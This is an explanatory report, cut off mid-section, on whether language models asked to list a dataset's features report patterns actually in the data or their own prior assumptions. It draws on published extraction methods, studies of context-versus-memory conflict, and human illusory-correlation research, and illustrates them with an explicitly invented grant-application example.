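# Does a Language Model Asked for a Dataset's Features Report the Data or Its Own Assumptions?

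## What feature extraction is and what a faithful feature would be

In feature extraction, a language model reads a collection of texts or records and lists, in words, properties that describe the items or tell them apart. Each property is a feature, which an item can either have or lack ("cites a concrete example") or have to a degree ("formal in tone"). Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, write a feature as a function φ: X → {0, 1}, which returns 1 if the statement holds for a text and 0 if it does not. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, instead use grades for some features, such as having a model rate the rigor of research abstracts as low, medium or high. The advantage over older methods is that people can read the result. Word counts produce many columns, each tied to a single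 word, and embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which a model represents a text's meaning, produce columns that people cannot interpret. A feature in words can be used directly in a regression or a scoring rubric.

Social scientists want such lists because a large collection may hold something nobody thought to measure. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) describes an economist who asks open-ended survey questions to avoid suggesting topics to respondents, and must then identify the topics from the replies. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2023) compares presidential speeches on immigrants. Its system reported that Obama's speeches more often argue for fair and just treatment, while Trump's more often refer to illegal immigrants as criminals.

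In hiring, the aim is to learn how applicants differ before deciding what to reward. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) tests this on 200 synthetic cover letters that answer a real Google advertisement for a security software engineer. People who study AI systems have the same need on a larger scale, since nobody can read every conversation a model has. The post *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* lists recurring behaviors in 100,000 chat transcripts of Google's Gemini, such as getting stuck in infinite loops.

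Suppose a foundation has 400 grant applications and asks a language model which features characterize them. (The foundation and all numbers about it in this report are invented.) The model reports "states a clear budget", "gives measurable outcomes" and "names local partners". This list would sound just as right if the model had never seen an application, because any handbook on grant writing recommends all three.

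### From items to a list

The crudest way to extract features is to paste the items into a prompt and ask a language model for their features. Most published methods break the job into steps, and each step changes what an analyst can learn about the data from the final list.

Feature extraction begins by showing the model a sample of the items at a time. A few hundred applications may not fit into one prompt, and even when they do, models tend to handle long inputs worse than short ones. Bravansky and colleagues show the model each text next to five others drawn at random, while Balek and colleagues show it 40 random rows of the dataset.

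A proposer, the model that names candidate features, writes its suggestions from the sample. Its prompt often contains much more than the sampled items. In Balek and colleagues' set-up, it also includes the dataset's name, a short description, the names of the text and target columns, and a definition of the target. A capable model could write a reasonable list of features from this additional information without seeing any items.

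Features proposed from different batches overlap. One batch of grant applications yields "includes an itemized budget", and the next yields "sets out costs clearly". The usual remedy is to turn each feature into an embedding, group nearby embeddings, and keep one feature per group. Bravansky and colleagues pick a member of each group at random. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* instead gives a model 100 random members of each group and asks for a label of around five words. Such a label reads better, but the model writes it from other features rather than directly from the transcripts.

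Next, an annotator (a model or a person) marks which features each item has. For the grants, this produces a table with 400 rows and one column per feature. This is the only step that compares each feature's wording with the individual items, and direct prompting leaves it out.

The last step is selection. Bravansky and colleagues drop every feature that fewer than 5% of the texts have. They then build a set from the rest one feature at a time, always adding the one that most helps a second language model predict the original texts when it is given a list of their features. Other methods keep the features that best separate two groups or best predict some result.

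### With an outcome and without one

That last choice depends on what the analyst is asking. In extraction from unlabelled data, the analyst asks what describes the items or what distinguishes one from another. In extraction against an outcome, the analyst asks which features are associated with a result recorded for each item, such as whether readers clicked on a headline or whether a college admitted a student. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, study the headline question using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a text's numerical representation into a few active units out of many.

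*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the version of the task in which each observation x has an outcome y. The features z = g(x) underlie the raw text, and the outcome depends on them, so y = f(g(x)). The model has to find both the features and the rule f that links them to the outcome. In one of the synthetic datasets, students with an A in math are admitted and the others are not, and the model must work out from descriptions of applicants that admission depends on the math grade.

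A comparison of two collections is the same task with the name of the collection as the outcome. Zhong and colleagues score a feature h on collections A and B by what they call its validity:

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over A) − (average of T(h, x) over B)

Here T(h, x) is how certain the annotators are, from 0 to 1, that h is true of item x. Suppose the foundation sorts its 400 applications into 200 funded and 200 declined, and 130 of the funded and 90 of the declined give measurable outcomes. If the annotators are always certain, the validity of this feature is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. A feature can have high validity without being useful. For example, if group A is the essays with high marks, "achieves higher scores" has perfect validity but is useless. Zhong and colleagues therefore rate relevance to the user's goal separately.

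Whether there is an outcome also determines which checks an analyst can run. Without one, an analyst can still count how many held-out items (items kept back from the extraction) have a feature, delete the feature from the texts to see whether the model stops reporting it, or compare the report with a data-blind list, which is what the model names when it knows the domain and the task but has seen no items. Planted features, which the makers of a test dataset build in so that the right answer is known, work with or without an outcome. An analyst does need an outcome to show that a feature predicts anything, to shuffle the labels, or to swap them to reverse a familiar pattern.

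### Where the task came from

The propose-and-check design goes back to Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, five texts from each of two groups, about as many as would fit in the prompt, and had it complete a sentence on how the groups differ. A separate model, the verifier, then tested about 60 candidate descriptions on 400 random pairs of texts each and ranked them. The trial covered 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class. The smaller GPT-3 model on its own came close to the human description in 4 of the 54 (7%). Adding the verifier raised that to 17, further training on examples of the task raised it to 33 (61%), and using the larger GPT-3 model raised it to 41 (76%).

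As a control in that study, the researchers replaced the proposer with a fixed list of descriptions they had written as training material, and let the verifier choose from it. This still produced a close match in 10 of the 54 datasets, although none of the descriptions came from the data being described. The study also tested the system on SUBJ, a dataset that researchers had been using to separate subjective from objective sentences. The prompt didn't mention this purpose, and the system described the "objective" class as film plot summaries and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. This was correct, because the makers of SUBJ had collected the sentences from those sources, but several later users had relied on the dataset's name to tell them what it contained.

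In 2023 the group added a stated goal to the prompt, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and split each collection in half, using one half to find features and the other to validate them. Adding the goal raised the share of proposals that the authors rated fully relevant from 52% to 79%. But it also gave the proposer a description of the domain, including how the two collections came about, so the proposer could answer from the description rather than the data.

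### Two distributions over features

An appendix to the 2022 paper contains the formula from which a definition of the problem can start. Zhong and colleagues offer it as a way of thinking about the task and did not build it into their system:

p(h | X, Y) ∝ p(h) × ∏ p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, h)

The left side is the probability of a description h after the model has seen the items X and their groups Y. On the right, the prior p(h) is the probability the model would assign to h for such data before seeing any of it, and the product measures how well h accounts for each item's group.

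If a reasoner followed the formula, its prior would matter less as it read more items. Suppose it starts out thinking that "gives measurable outcomes" is 100 times likelier to separate funded from declined applications than "describes an earlier project that failed", and each application it reads favors the failed project by a factor of 1.2. After ten applications, it would still favor measurable outcomes by about 16 to 1. It would take 26 applications for it to favor the failed project. A proposer that sees ten texts would therefore rely on its prior even if it reasoned perfectly, and there is no guarantee that a language model weighs evidence this way, however many texts it sees.

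The same model will not return the same list every time, so we can ask how often it reports a feature over many runs. Running the model with both the domain description and the data gives one distribution over features, and running it with the description alone gives another. A data-blind list is a draw from the second distribution. An analyst wants to know how much the two distributions differ, and whether the first changes when the data change.

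Neither measurement is enough alone. Suppose the model reports "states a clear budget" in 48 of 50 runs with the applications and in 47 of 50 without them. The model may be ignoring the applications, or many of them may really state clear budgets. Removing the budgets and running the model again can show which is true. If it still reports the feature in 48 runs, it isn't getting the feature from the applications. A large gap between the distributions with and without the applications is not proof that the model found what they have in common, because adding twenty pages of any text to a prompt can change what a model writes.

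A faithful feature is present in the data, varies between items, and appears in the report because of the data. The relevant failure is prior contamination, in which the model reports a feature, or omits a real one, because of its prior rather than the data. This contamination can take four forms, and the grant applications can provide examples of each.

A reported feature may be absent or nearly absent from the data. If only three of the 400 applications name a local partner but the model reports "names local partners", an annotator who reads all 400 will normally catch the error, unless the annotator shares the model's expectation. Zhong and colleagues recognized this risk early. Their system found that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's, and they noted that raters who associate women with family could produce such a finding on their own.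 A feature's near-absence does not prove contamination, because the model may have seen a sample that included one of the three applications.

A feature may also be present in nearly every item. If the foundation's form has a compulsory budget page, perhaps 396 of the 400 applications state a clear budget. This feature describes the collection accurately but is nearly useless for distinguishing the applications. Even if all four exceptions were among the declined, its validity would be only 0.02. The 5% floor that Bravansky and colleagues apply removes rare features but keeps common ones like this.

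A feature can be true of the data even though the model would have reported it whatever the data contained, and this problem is harder to notice. Suppose 220 of the 400 applications give measurable outcomes. The feature varies across applications, annotators confirm it, and with the split above it helps predict funding. But the model would have listed it even if none of the applications had given measurable outcomes. The findings on Obama and Trump may be like this. Human raters confirmed both on speeches held back from the extraction, but anyone who followed American politics could have written them without reading a speech.

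Features can predict well even when the model did not get them from the data. Arnaudo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a brief description of a persuasion task and no data, and it named 16 features. On real online debates, those features identified the reply that had changed someone's mind 61.25% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 29 features that their own method had drawn from the debates scored 62.63%. This need not matter to someone who only wants a predictor, but it is a serious problem for someone who presents the list as a finding about these debates, because a list that would have been the same whatever the debates contained is no evidence about them.

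Finally, a real pattern may be missing because nobody would expect it. Imagine that 90 of the applications describe an earlier project that failed, and that 70 of those 90 won funding. No handbook recommends describing a failure, the proposer never suggests it as a feature, and the later steps can only merge, count and rank what the proposer suggested. Carlson relates this to the streetlight effect, the habit of looking for lost keys where the light is good. It is probably the most serious of the four, since unexpected patterns were the reason for reading the applications. It is also the hardest to attribute to the prior. When Arnaudo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 200 cover letters at once, its features tracked 13 of the 16 planted ones. They attribute such misses to the difficulty of handling so much text in one prompt, and the experiment provides no evidence that the model's prior about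 cover letters caused it to miss the other three.

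## How assumptions about a domain get into the features

A model's assumptions about a domain can enter at any step of an extraction, starting with the task description. A prompt that begins "These are applications to a charitable foundation" is enough to suggest the usual advice on grant writing. If the applications come in a spreadsheet with columns called "budget_total", "partner_orgs" and "outcome_metrics", the column names alone suggest the clear budget, local partners and measurable outcomes that the model went on to report.

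### From the prompt to the final list

Column names affect how a model uses data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, gave five models rows of numbers from 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict a missing value, with and without column names. The names raised the median R² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average) by 0.343 when the models had only five rows to learn from, and by 0.04 when they had 100. When the researchers attached the names to the wrong columns, most of the benefit at five rows disappeared, so the models had been using what they knew about the named quantities. Also telling the models to treat the names as informative added only 0.014. The task was numerical prediction, not feature extraction, but the result suggests that a model will use its prior assumptions about named columns even when the analyst doesn't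 ask it to.

Names inside the items can have the same effect. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude a table of 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers and told it to rank the 20 best drug targets using only the supplied measurements. When Cuccarese replaced the gene names with codes such as Gene_088, an average of 16% of the top 20 changed. In colorectal cancer, the well-known cancer gene KRAS ranked fifth under a code but first under its name, which Claude justified by citing existing drugs that the table did not mention. The change was larger where the measurements separated the genes poorly, at 25% in glioblastoma compared with 10% in acute myeloid leukemia. Two runs on an identical prompt can also differ, so the names may not explain all of the change, but famous genes consistently rose when Claude could see their names, and obscure genes with strong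 measurements fell. In the grant applications, a model that recognizes a large charity might report "has a strong track record" even if the charity's application never describes one.

Assumptions can also enter through example features in the prompt. An analyst who wants short features in a consistent format may show the model two or three, such as "states a clear budget" and "gives measurable outcomes". The model may then return these as findings, or similar ones such as "has a realistic timeline". A feature about how applicants describe failure is much further from the examples than another item from the handbook would be. This is a practical risk, because the prompt used to list behaviors in the Gemini transcripts also included examples.

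The sample may then be too small to correct these assumptions. In the foundation's data, describing an earlier failure is a better clue than giving measurable outcomes. It appears in 70 of the 200 funded applications and 20 of the 200 declined ones, for a validity of 0.25, against 0.20 for measurable outcomes. But if a proposer reads five funded and five declined applications, the funded group will have at least two more that describe a failure in only about 42% of samples. A gap of that size in measurable outcomes is slightly rarer, at about 38%, but a model can name measurable outcomes without having noticed any gap.

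Even if the proposer reports the failures, the merging step can lose them. Say one batch yields "admits that an earlier project failed and explains what changed", and several others yield "describes successful past projects". These sentences are close in meaning, so the merging step may put them in one group. Arnaudo and colleagues, for instance, use a second model call to sort differently worded descriptions into a shared set. A model labeling this group is likely to produce something familiar, such as "demonstrates relevant experience". Suppose another 100 funded and 130 declined applications describe successful projects. The merged feature then holds for 170 funded and 150 declined applications, and its validity is 0.10, where the original feature had 0.25. The annotator gets only the new label, so the final table would not show that there had been a stronger feature.

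An analyst may also ask for the "interesting" features. The applications don't determine what is interesting, so the model has to use a standard from elsewhere, most likely from what people usually write about grants. It might leave out "repeats phrases from the foundation's website" as trivial, even if that feature separates the two groups well. If the analyst asks for ten interesting features and the model has found only four, the easiest way to reach ten is to add six that appear in any grant handbook.

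### Why likely text favors stereotypes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model to minimize

L = −∑ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the condition is everything before it. The model therefore learns to give high probability to whatever tends to follow similar passages. After "Strong grant applications usually", people tend to write about budgets and outcomes. A stereotype is something that many people write about a subject, which makes it likely text.

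The same formula also conditions on the applications in the prompt, and a perfect predictor would make full use of them. But there can't be much training text in which 400 applications precede an accurate account of how they differ, while there are many lists of advice based on a topic alone, so a model is probably better at producing the advice. *Cluster-guided LLM-Based Anonymization of Software Analytics Data* (2025) offers a similar explanation for a different task, in which models altered software records to protect privacy. It suggests that the models were more inclined to produce values that looked realistic than values that met a statistical objective. This is an interpretation of the results, so it only weakly supports the account given here.

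Later stages of training may strengthen this tendency. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, point out that developers then reward models for agreeing with established facts, which could make a model less likely to accept a prompt that departs from them. How this happens inside the model is less clear. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two proposed faults. In one, some attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, fail to retain information from the prompt. In the other, different components overwrite that information with learned knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding that heads that favor the prompt and heads that favor learned knowledge ("memory heads") can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, so switching off a few memory heads is unlikely to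 be a reliable fix.

### When the prompt contradicts what a model has learned

Models usually use a fact that the prompt states outright, although early experiments suggested otherwise. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models often repeated a memorized fact when the passage in front of them contradicted it, as *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) recounts. But they created the contradictions by swapping one name for another, which can leave a passage that makes little sense. When Xie and colleagues used fluent, coherent passages in 2024, models followed the passage 96% of the time. In the newer tests in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of the five models followed a single supplied passage in about 94% to 100% of cases.

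In feature extraction, the model has to infer patterns from many items, because no single application states that describing a failure goes with being funded. Models do much worse when they must reason from a surprising premise. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal statement and then asked a yes-or-no question that depended on it. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% when the statement agreed with common knowledge, such as when the models were told that excessive rain causes flooding and asked whether it damages infrastructure. When the statement added something new, such as that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, models without extra training answered 60% to 75% of the questions correctly. When it contradicted common knowledge, such as that rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to near 50%, about the same as guessing. Training GPT-4o further on 160 examples raised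 its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

*The CRISTAL Method* (2026) reports an experiment closer to extraction against an outcome. The models saw labelled examples of assets, described by indicators such as mismanagement, and had to classify others as "high growth" or "time-bomb". When the researchers swapped the two labels, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to about 0.4, no better than chance, and the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also fell to chance. But the labels kept their ordinary English meaning, and "high growth" is an odd name for a badly managed asset, so the models may have relied on the meaning of the labels over the examples. That would be a problem for the foundation too, since "funded" and "declined" also suggest which applications ought to be good.

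Ma and colleagues used physical formulas to test how many contrary examples it takes to overcome a model's prior. One formula gives how far a beam bends under a load, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. Depth and width were always equal in the examples, so the models could not tell from them which mattered more. The models then had to predict cases in which the two differed. The researchers scored each answer from +1, if the model treated the inputs as their names imply, to −1, if it treated them the other way round. Across 12 such tasks, the median score with five examples was 0.89. When the researchers replaced all five examples with ones in which the inputs had swapped roles, the score fell only to −0.24. When the inputs had neutral descriptions instead of names, the same replacement lowered the score from 0 to −0.86.

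As the number of contrary examples rose to 20, the influence of the names faded towards zero. In four of the five models, it faded roughly as predicted by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with data, though only for problems with two inputs and a numerical answer. The weight of the prior varied widely between models, from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 0 means that the names have no effect and 1 means that the model ignores the examples. A heavy prior helped when the examples were ambiguous and the names were right. In those cases, Gemini's typical error was 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek.

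A proposer that reads only five or ten applications at a time is still strongly influenced by names. Splitting 400 applications into 80 batches of five doesn't solve this, because the model starts from the same prior in every batch. It could propose "States a clear budget" 80 times, and the feature would look well supported only because it was repeated.

Models can also overreact to new data. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose a series of experiments and tracked their beliefs after each result. The models changed their beliefs more than a rational agent would, and their prior knowledge helped on average but not reliably. In feature extraction, the same overreaction would produce wrong features that come from accidents of a batch rather than from a strong prior. If three of ten sampled applications involve school gardens, for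 example, the model might report gardening as a feature of the whole collection.

How much a model's assumptions influence its answers probably also depends on the kind of feature. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a conflict with learned knowledge lowered every model's performance on every type of task except those that require no knowledge. Deciding whether an application's plan is "realistic" requires a good deal of knowledge, so I expect the model's assumptions to have more influence there than in checking whether the application contains the word "budget", which requires almost none.

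### People who saw the associations they expected

Psychologists documented the same kind of error in people in the 1960s. Loren Chapman called it illusory correlation, where observers report that two things go together when they are unrelated, less related than reported, or related in the opposite direction. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes Loren and Jean Chapman's experiments with the Draw-a-Person test, in which a clinician infers a patient's personality traits from the patient's drawing of a person.

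In the 1967 study, the Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing go with which symptoms. Of these, 91% said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasized head indicates intelligence, although many earlier studies had found no such links. The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two symptoms of the man who supposedly drew it, such as being suspicious of other people or worrying about how manly he was. They assigned the symptoms at random, so they were unrelated to the drawings. Afterwards, the students reported the same associations as the clinicians, including the one between unusual eyes and suspiciousness.

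The students saw each drawing for 30 seconds. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) notes that the effect was just as strong when participants went through the drawings once a day for three days or looked at each one for as long as they liked.

The Chapmans' 1969 study used the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. Most of the clinicians the Chapmans asked believed that certain answers, such as feminine clothing, indicated homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classified as a disorder. The Chapmans again paired answers with statements about the patients so that the two were uncorrelated, but students again reported the clinicians' associations. In a later summary, *Test results are what you think they are*, Chapman and Chapman (1982) suggested that clinicians may project their own preconceptions onto the patient when they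 interpret such tests.

Training in a field doesn't necessarily keep people from reporting associations that don't exist. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham that used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Undergraduates reported nonexistent associations for six of ten behaviors, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine.

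King and Koehler measured the expectations separately. They gave 78 students 40 handwriting samples with randomly assigned personality profiles and asked which features of handwriting went with which traits. Another 80 students, who saw no handwriting, rated how similar words such as "fast" and "impulsive" are in meaning. These ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the first group's average judgments, while the actual correlations in the samples and profiles accounted for almost none. Half of the first group saw profiles with every score reversed, yet the two halves' judgments agreed closely (r = 0.83).

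In a second experiment, the researchers built in correlations of 0.95 or more, half of them opposite to what people expect. On a scale from -4 to 4, students rated the link between small handwriting and modesty at 1.83 when it was present, but the reversed link at only 0.55. When fast writers were almost always cautious, students still reported that they were impulsive. Speed was among the handwriting features that raters judged least consistently, which may have left more room for interpretation.

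The comparison with language models holds for the overall pattern but less well for the causes. In that pattern, judgments made without the data predict what people report after seeing it, and reversing the data changes the report too little. The students in the handwriting study had to put the samples away before answering, so they may have better remembered the cases that fitted their expectations. A model still has every item in its prompt when it answers. The students also judged pairs of features and traits that the researchers had chosen, while a proposer has to generate the features itself.

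Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a different illusion in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, comparing nine models with 100 people per task. In one task, participants read 26 statements about animal community A and 13 about community B, with the same proportion of good behavior in each, and chose a teammate from one of them. Most models favored A more strongly than people did. Neither community has a stereotype, so this result concerns how often each appears rather than what a model already expects of it. Choosing A can also be sensible, because there is more evidence about it. Someone who began with no view about either community would estimate the share of good behavior at 67.9% in A and 66.7% in B.

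### Missing features because the input is long

There is a simpler explanation for many omissions, and Arnaudo and colleagues favor it for their cover letters: the model had too much to read. A long input may dilute the model's attention. An attention head gives each token in the input a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If one relevant token scores d higher than each of the other N − 1, its weight is

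w = eᵈ / (eᵈ + N − 1)

With d = 7, the token gets about 35% of the weight in an input of 2,000 tokens and about 0.5% in an input of 200,000. Real models have many heads and can learn to score relevant tokens much higher, so this example only illustrates the tendency.

The two explanations predict different omissions. If the prior is responsible, the model should miss features it would not have expected, whatever the length of the input. If dilution is responsible, it should miss more features, both expected and unexpected, as the input grows, and moving the relevant items may change which features it misses. Suppose the analyst edits the applications so that exactly 30% state a clear budget and 30% describe a failed project. The analyst then runs the extraction 50 times on all 400 applications and 50 times on a sample of 20 with the same shares. The invented counts below show how many times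 out of 50 the model might report each feature.

| Cause of omissions | Budget, 20 applications | Failure, 20 applications | Budget, 400 applications | Failure, 400 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 45 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Dilution only | 45 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Both together | 45 | 35 | 40 | 10 |

The last row is quite plausible. If a long input weakens the evidence that reaches the answer, the prior has more influence on that answer, much as Cuccarese found larger changes where the measurements were less clear. As the input grows, the model would then keep reporting the expected feature more reliably than the unexpected one.

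Dilution alone is a poor explanation for features that the model adds. If three of the 400 applications name a local partner and the model reports "names local partners" as typical, overlooked text can't fully explain the error, because it doesn't account for where the idea that partners are typical came from. Using smaller batches to reduce dilution makes each application easier to take into account, but it also gives the model less evidence to overcome its prior.

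## Extraction methods that leave the model less room to guess

In direct prompting, a language model decides in a single call which features exist, how to word them and which to list. It could base all three decisions on its prior assumptions, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this. Three newer designs take some of these decisions away from the model. HypotheSAEs chooses which features to report with a regression and uses the language model only to name them. Dataset featurization lets the model propose features freely but keeps only those that help a second model predict the texts. Arnaudo and colleagues have the model compare two items at a time, then fit a statistical model to estimate which of the features it cites actually separate the items.

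### Choosing a feature before naming it

Movva and colleagues designed HypotheSAEs for extraction against an outcome. The method first turns each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and trains a sparse autoencoder to rebuild that embedding from a few active units. For an embedding e, the network computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c))

ê = Vz + b

where training sets the values of W, V, b and c. TopK keeps the k largest entries and changes the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative entries. The result z holds the activity of each unit, and ê is the rebuilt embedding, which training brings as close to e as possible. Since only a few units can be active for any one text, each tends to settle on one recognizable property, such as mentioning a protest. The researchers used 4,096 units with 32 active at a time for speeches in the US Congress, but only 32 units with four active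 for a set of Wikipedia articles.

The next step is the first to use the outcome. A regression predicts it from the activity of all the units, with a penalty on large weights that pushes most weights to exactly zero. A higher penalty leaves fewer units, so an analyst who wants 20 features adjusts the penalty until 20 units remain.

A language model names the remaining units only after these steps. For each unit, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes down a feature that distinguishes the first group. It does this three times with different samples. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks 200 texts for each suggested name, and the method keeps the name whose marks best match the unit's activity.

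The naming prompt doesn't mention the outcome, so at the foundation GPT-4o would read 20 applications without learning which had won funding. It would then have less reason to repeat advice about winning grants. It would also have to explain how ten of the applications differ from the other ten, and "states a clear budget" wouldn't distinguish them if all 20 did so. The prompt does contain three example features, but two of them concern colors and epilepsy, so an analyst would easily notice if the model copied those.

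### How much a poor name can cost

The regression picks a unit because the unit predicts the outcome, but the analyst receives a name, which may predict less well. Movva and colleagues measure both with a separation score. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, it is

S = |average Y where the unit is active or the feature holds − average Y elsewhere|

The separation score compares the funding rates of applications with and without a feature, while validity compares how common the feature is in each outcome group. Of the 90 applications that describe an earlier failure, 70 won funding (78%), compared with 130 of the other 310 (42%), so that feature has a separation score of 0.36. The score for giving measurable outcomes is 0.20.

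The researchers prove that a name can't change the score by more than a fixed amount:

|S(feature) − S(unit)| ≤ δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the feature, share where the unit is inactive)

Precision is the share of texts with the feature that activate the unit. Recall is the share of texts activating the unit that have the feature.

Suppose a unit is active on 40 of the 400 applications and has a separation score of 0.30. GPT-4o gives it a name that fits 38 applications, including 34 of those 40. Precision is then about 0.90, recall is 0.85 and the denominator is 0.90, so δ is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17. The named feature's separation score must therefore be at least 0.13.

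The bound comes from counting mismatches. Six of the unit's 40 applications lack the feature, so replacing the unit's set with the feature's set can change the set's share of funded applications by at most 6/40, or 0.15. The same mismatches can change the share among applications outside the set by less than 0.02, because that group is much larger.

This guarantee is weak for small effects. In the study's headline data, only one of the 15 significant features had a separation score above 0.17. If the units behind these features scored about the same, a name as good as the one in the example would usually leave no guaranteed effect. The feature might still predict well, but the analyst would have to measure that on held-out items. The bound also covers only prediction, so it can't show whether a name matches a unit because GPT-4o read the texts carefully or because a stock phrase happened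 to fit.

Names for the same unit can vary a lot in how well they fit. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the researchers generated ten names for each of 20 units and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. (This check uses only strongly and weakly active texts, so its precision and recall aren't the ones in the bound.) The median unit's best name scored 0.79 and its worst 0.53. The best names for the 20 units together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 61% for the worst names. One unit's best name was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", while its worst was a vaguer description of a restaurant responding to a complaint. That worst name had almost no relation to the rating.

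The F1 check also gives high scores to features that every item has. With 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active texts, a name that fits all 200 has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. A name that fits 45 of the strongly active texts and two of the weakly active ones scores 0.61. At the foundation, "states a clear budget" could therefore outscore "admits that an earlier project failed". A later test on held-out applications would show that the budget feature predicts nothing, but the method would already have discarded the better name.

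### What HypotheSAEs recovered

To test the method against known answers, Movva and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had sorted into detailed topics. They set the outcome to 1 for texts in the most common topics and 0 for the rest, and checked whether their method and three others could recover those topics. BERTopic groups texts by their embeddings and has a language model label each group. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model name the network's units, but it doesn't force most units to be inactive. HypoGeniC is the closest to direct prompting, because a language model reads labelled examples, proposes features, and proposes more after seeing examples that the earlier features got wrong.

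The table shows the average F1 between the recovered features and the true topics. The last column counts the proposed features that remained significant predictors on held-out items from three real datasets of headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches. Each method proposed 20 features per dataset.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics | Significant features |
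|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 45 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 23 of 60 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 20 of 60 |

The recovery tests somewhat favored HypotheSAEs, because the researchers chose which texts to show GPT-4o so that the names would be about as specific as the true topics. Someone exploring an unfamiliar collection couldn't do that. BERTopic's names for the bills were also closer in meaning to the true topics than HypotheSAEs' names were. And a name can match a topic in meaning but fit the texts poorly. The name "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" counted as a full match for a topic on Atlantic storms, but its F1 was only 0.52.

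The significance count comes from a regression that includes all 20 features at once, so it favors lists whose features don't overlap. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, with an R² of 0.78 against 0.76. But one of HypoGeniC's strongest features was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating and which a model could have written without reading a review. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

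The difference is clearer in the congressional speeches, which date from 2005 to 2007. HypoGeniC produced predictable features, such as Republicans focusing on national security and immigration enforcement and Democrats discussing healthcare and civil rights. Some of HypotheSAEs' features were equally predictable, such as Democrats criticizing tax breaks for the wealthy, but its strongest Republican feature was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine request in Senate procedure. Few people would have guessed this from what they know about the parties. Republicans probably used the phrase more because they controlled both chambers at the time and so handled more of the scheduling. BERTopic, which also groups the texts before passing them to a language model, found a very similar feature, while neither NLParam nor HypoGeniC had one among its significant features.

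But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. HypoGeniC proposed its features with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o that the other methods used. It also learned from 20,000 speech excerpts, compared with 114,000 for HypotheSAEs, because reading them all would have cost too much. Even on the smaller sample, HypoGeniC cost $11.02, compared with $1.29 for HypotheSAEs and $69.92 for NLParam. All three competitors also used the data, so the results don't show how many of the 45 significant features a model would have named without seeing it.

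Some evidence suggests that the features were new. An earlier study used a language model to propose five features of successful headlines, which people then validated. Those five predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the 15 significant features from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant alongside the earlier five.

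The foundation would struggle to use this method on its own. Even with about 14,000 headlines, the autoencoder lost a good deal of the embeddings' predictive power (0.08 in AUC), and enlarging it didn't help, perhaps because there was too little data. Four hundred applications are almost certainly too few, although the foundation could train the autoencoder on a larger collection from elsewhere. The applications are also too long for the naming step, which cuts each text to 256 words, so GPT-4o would never see a failed project described on page 12.

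### Keeping the features that help predict the texts

Bravansky and colleagues' method does not need an outcome. In their main tests, GPT-4o proposes five features for each of 500 texts, and merging reduces these 2,500 proposals to 500. GPT-4o also marks which texts have each feature, and the method then removes features found in fewer than 5% of the texts.

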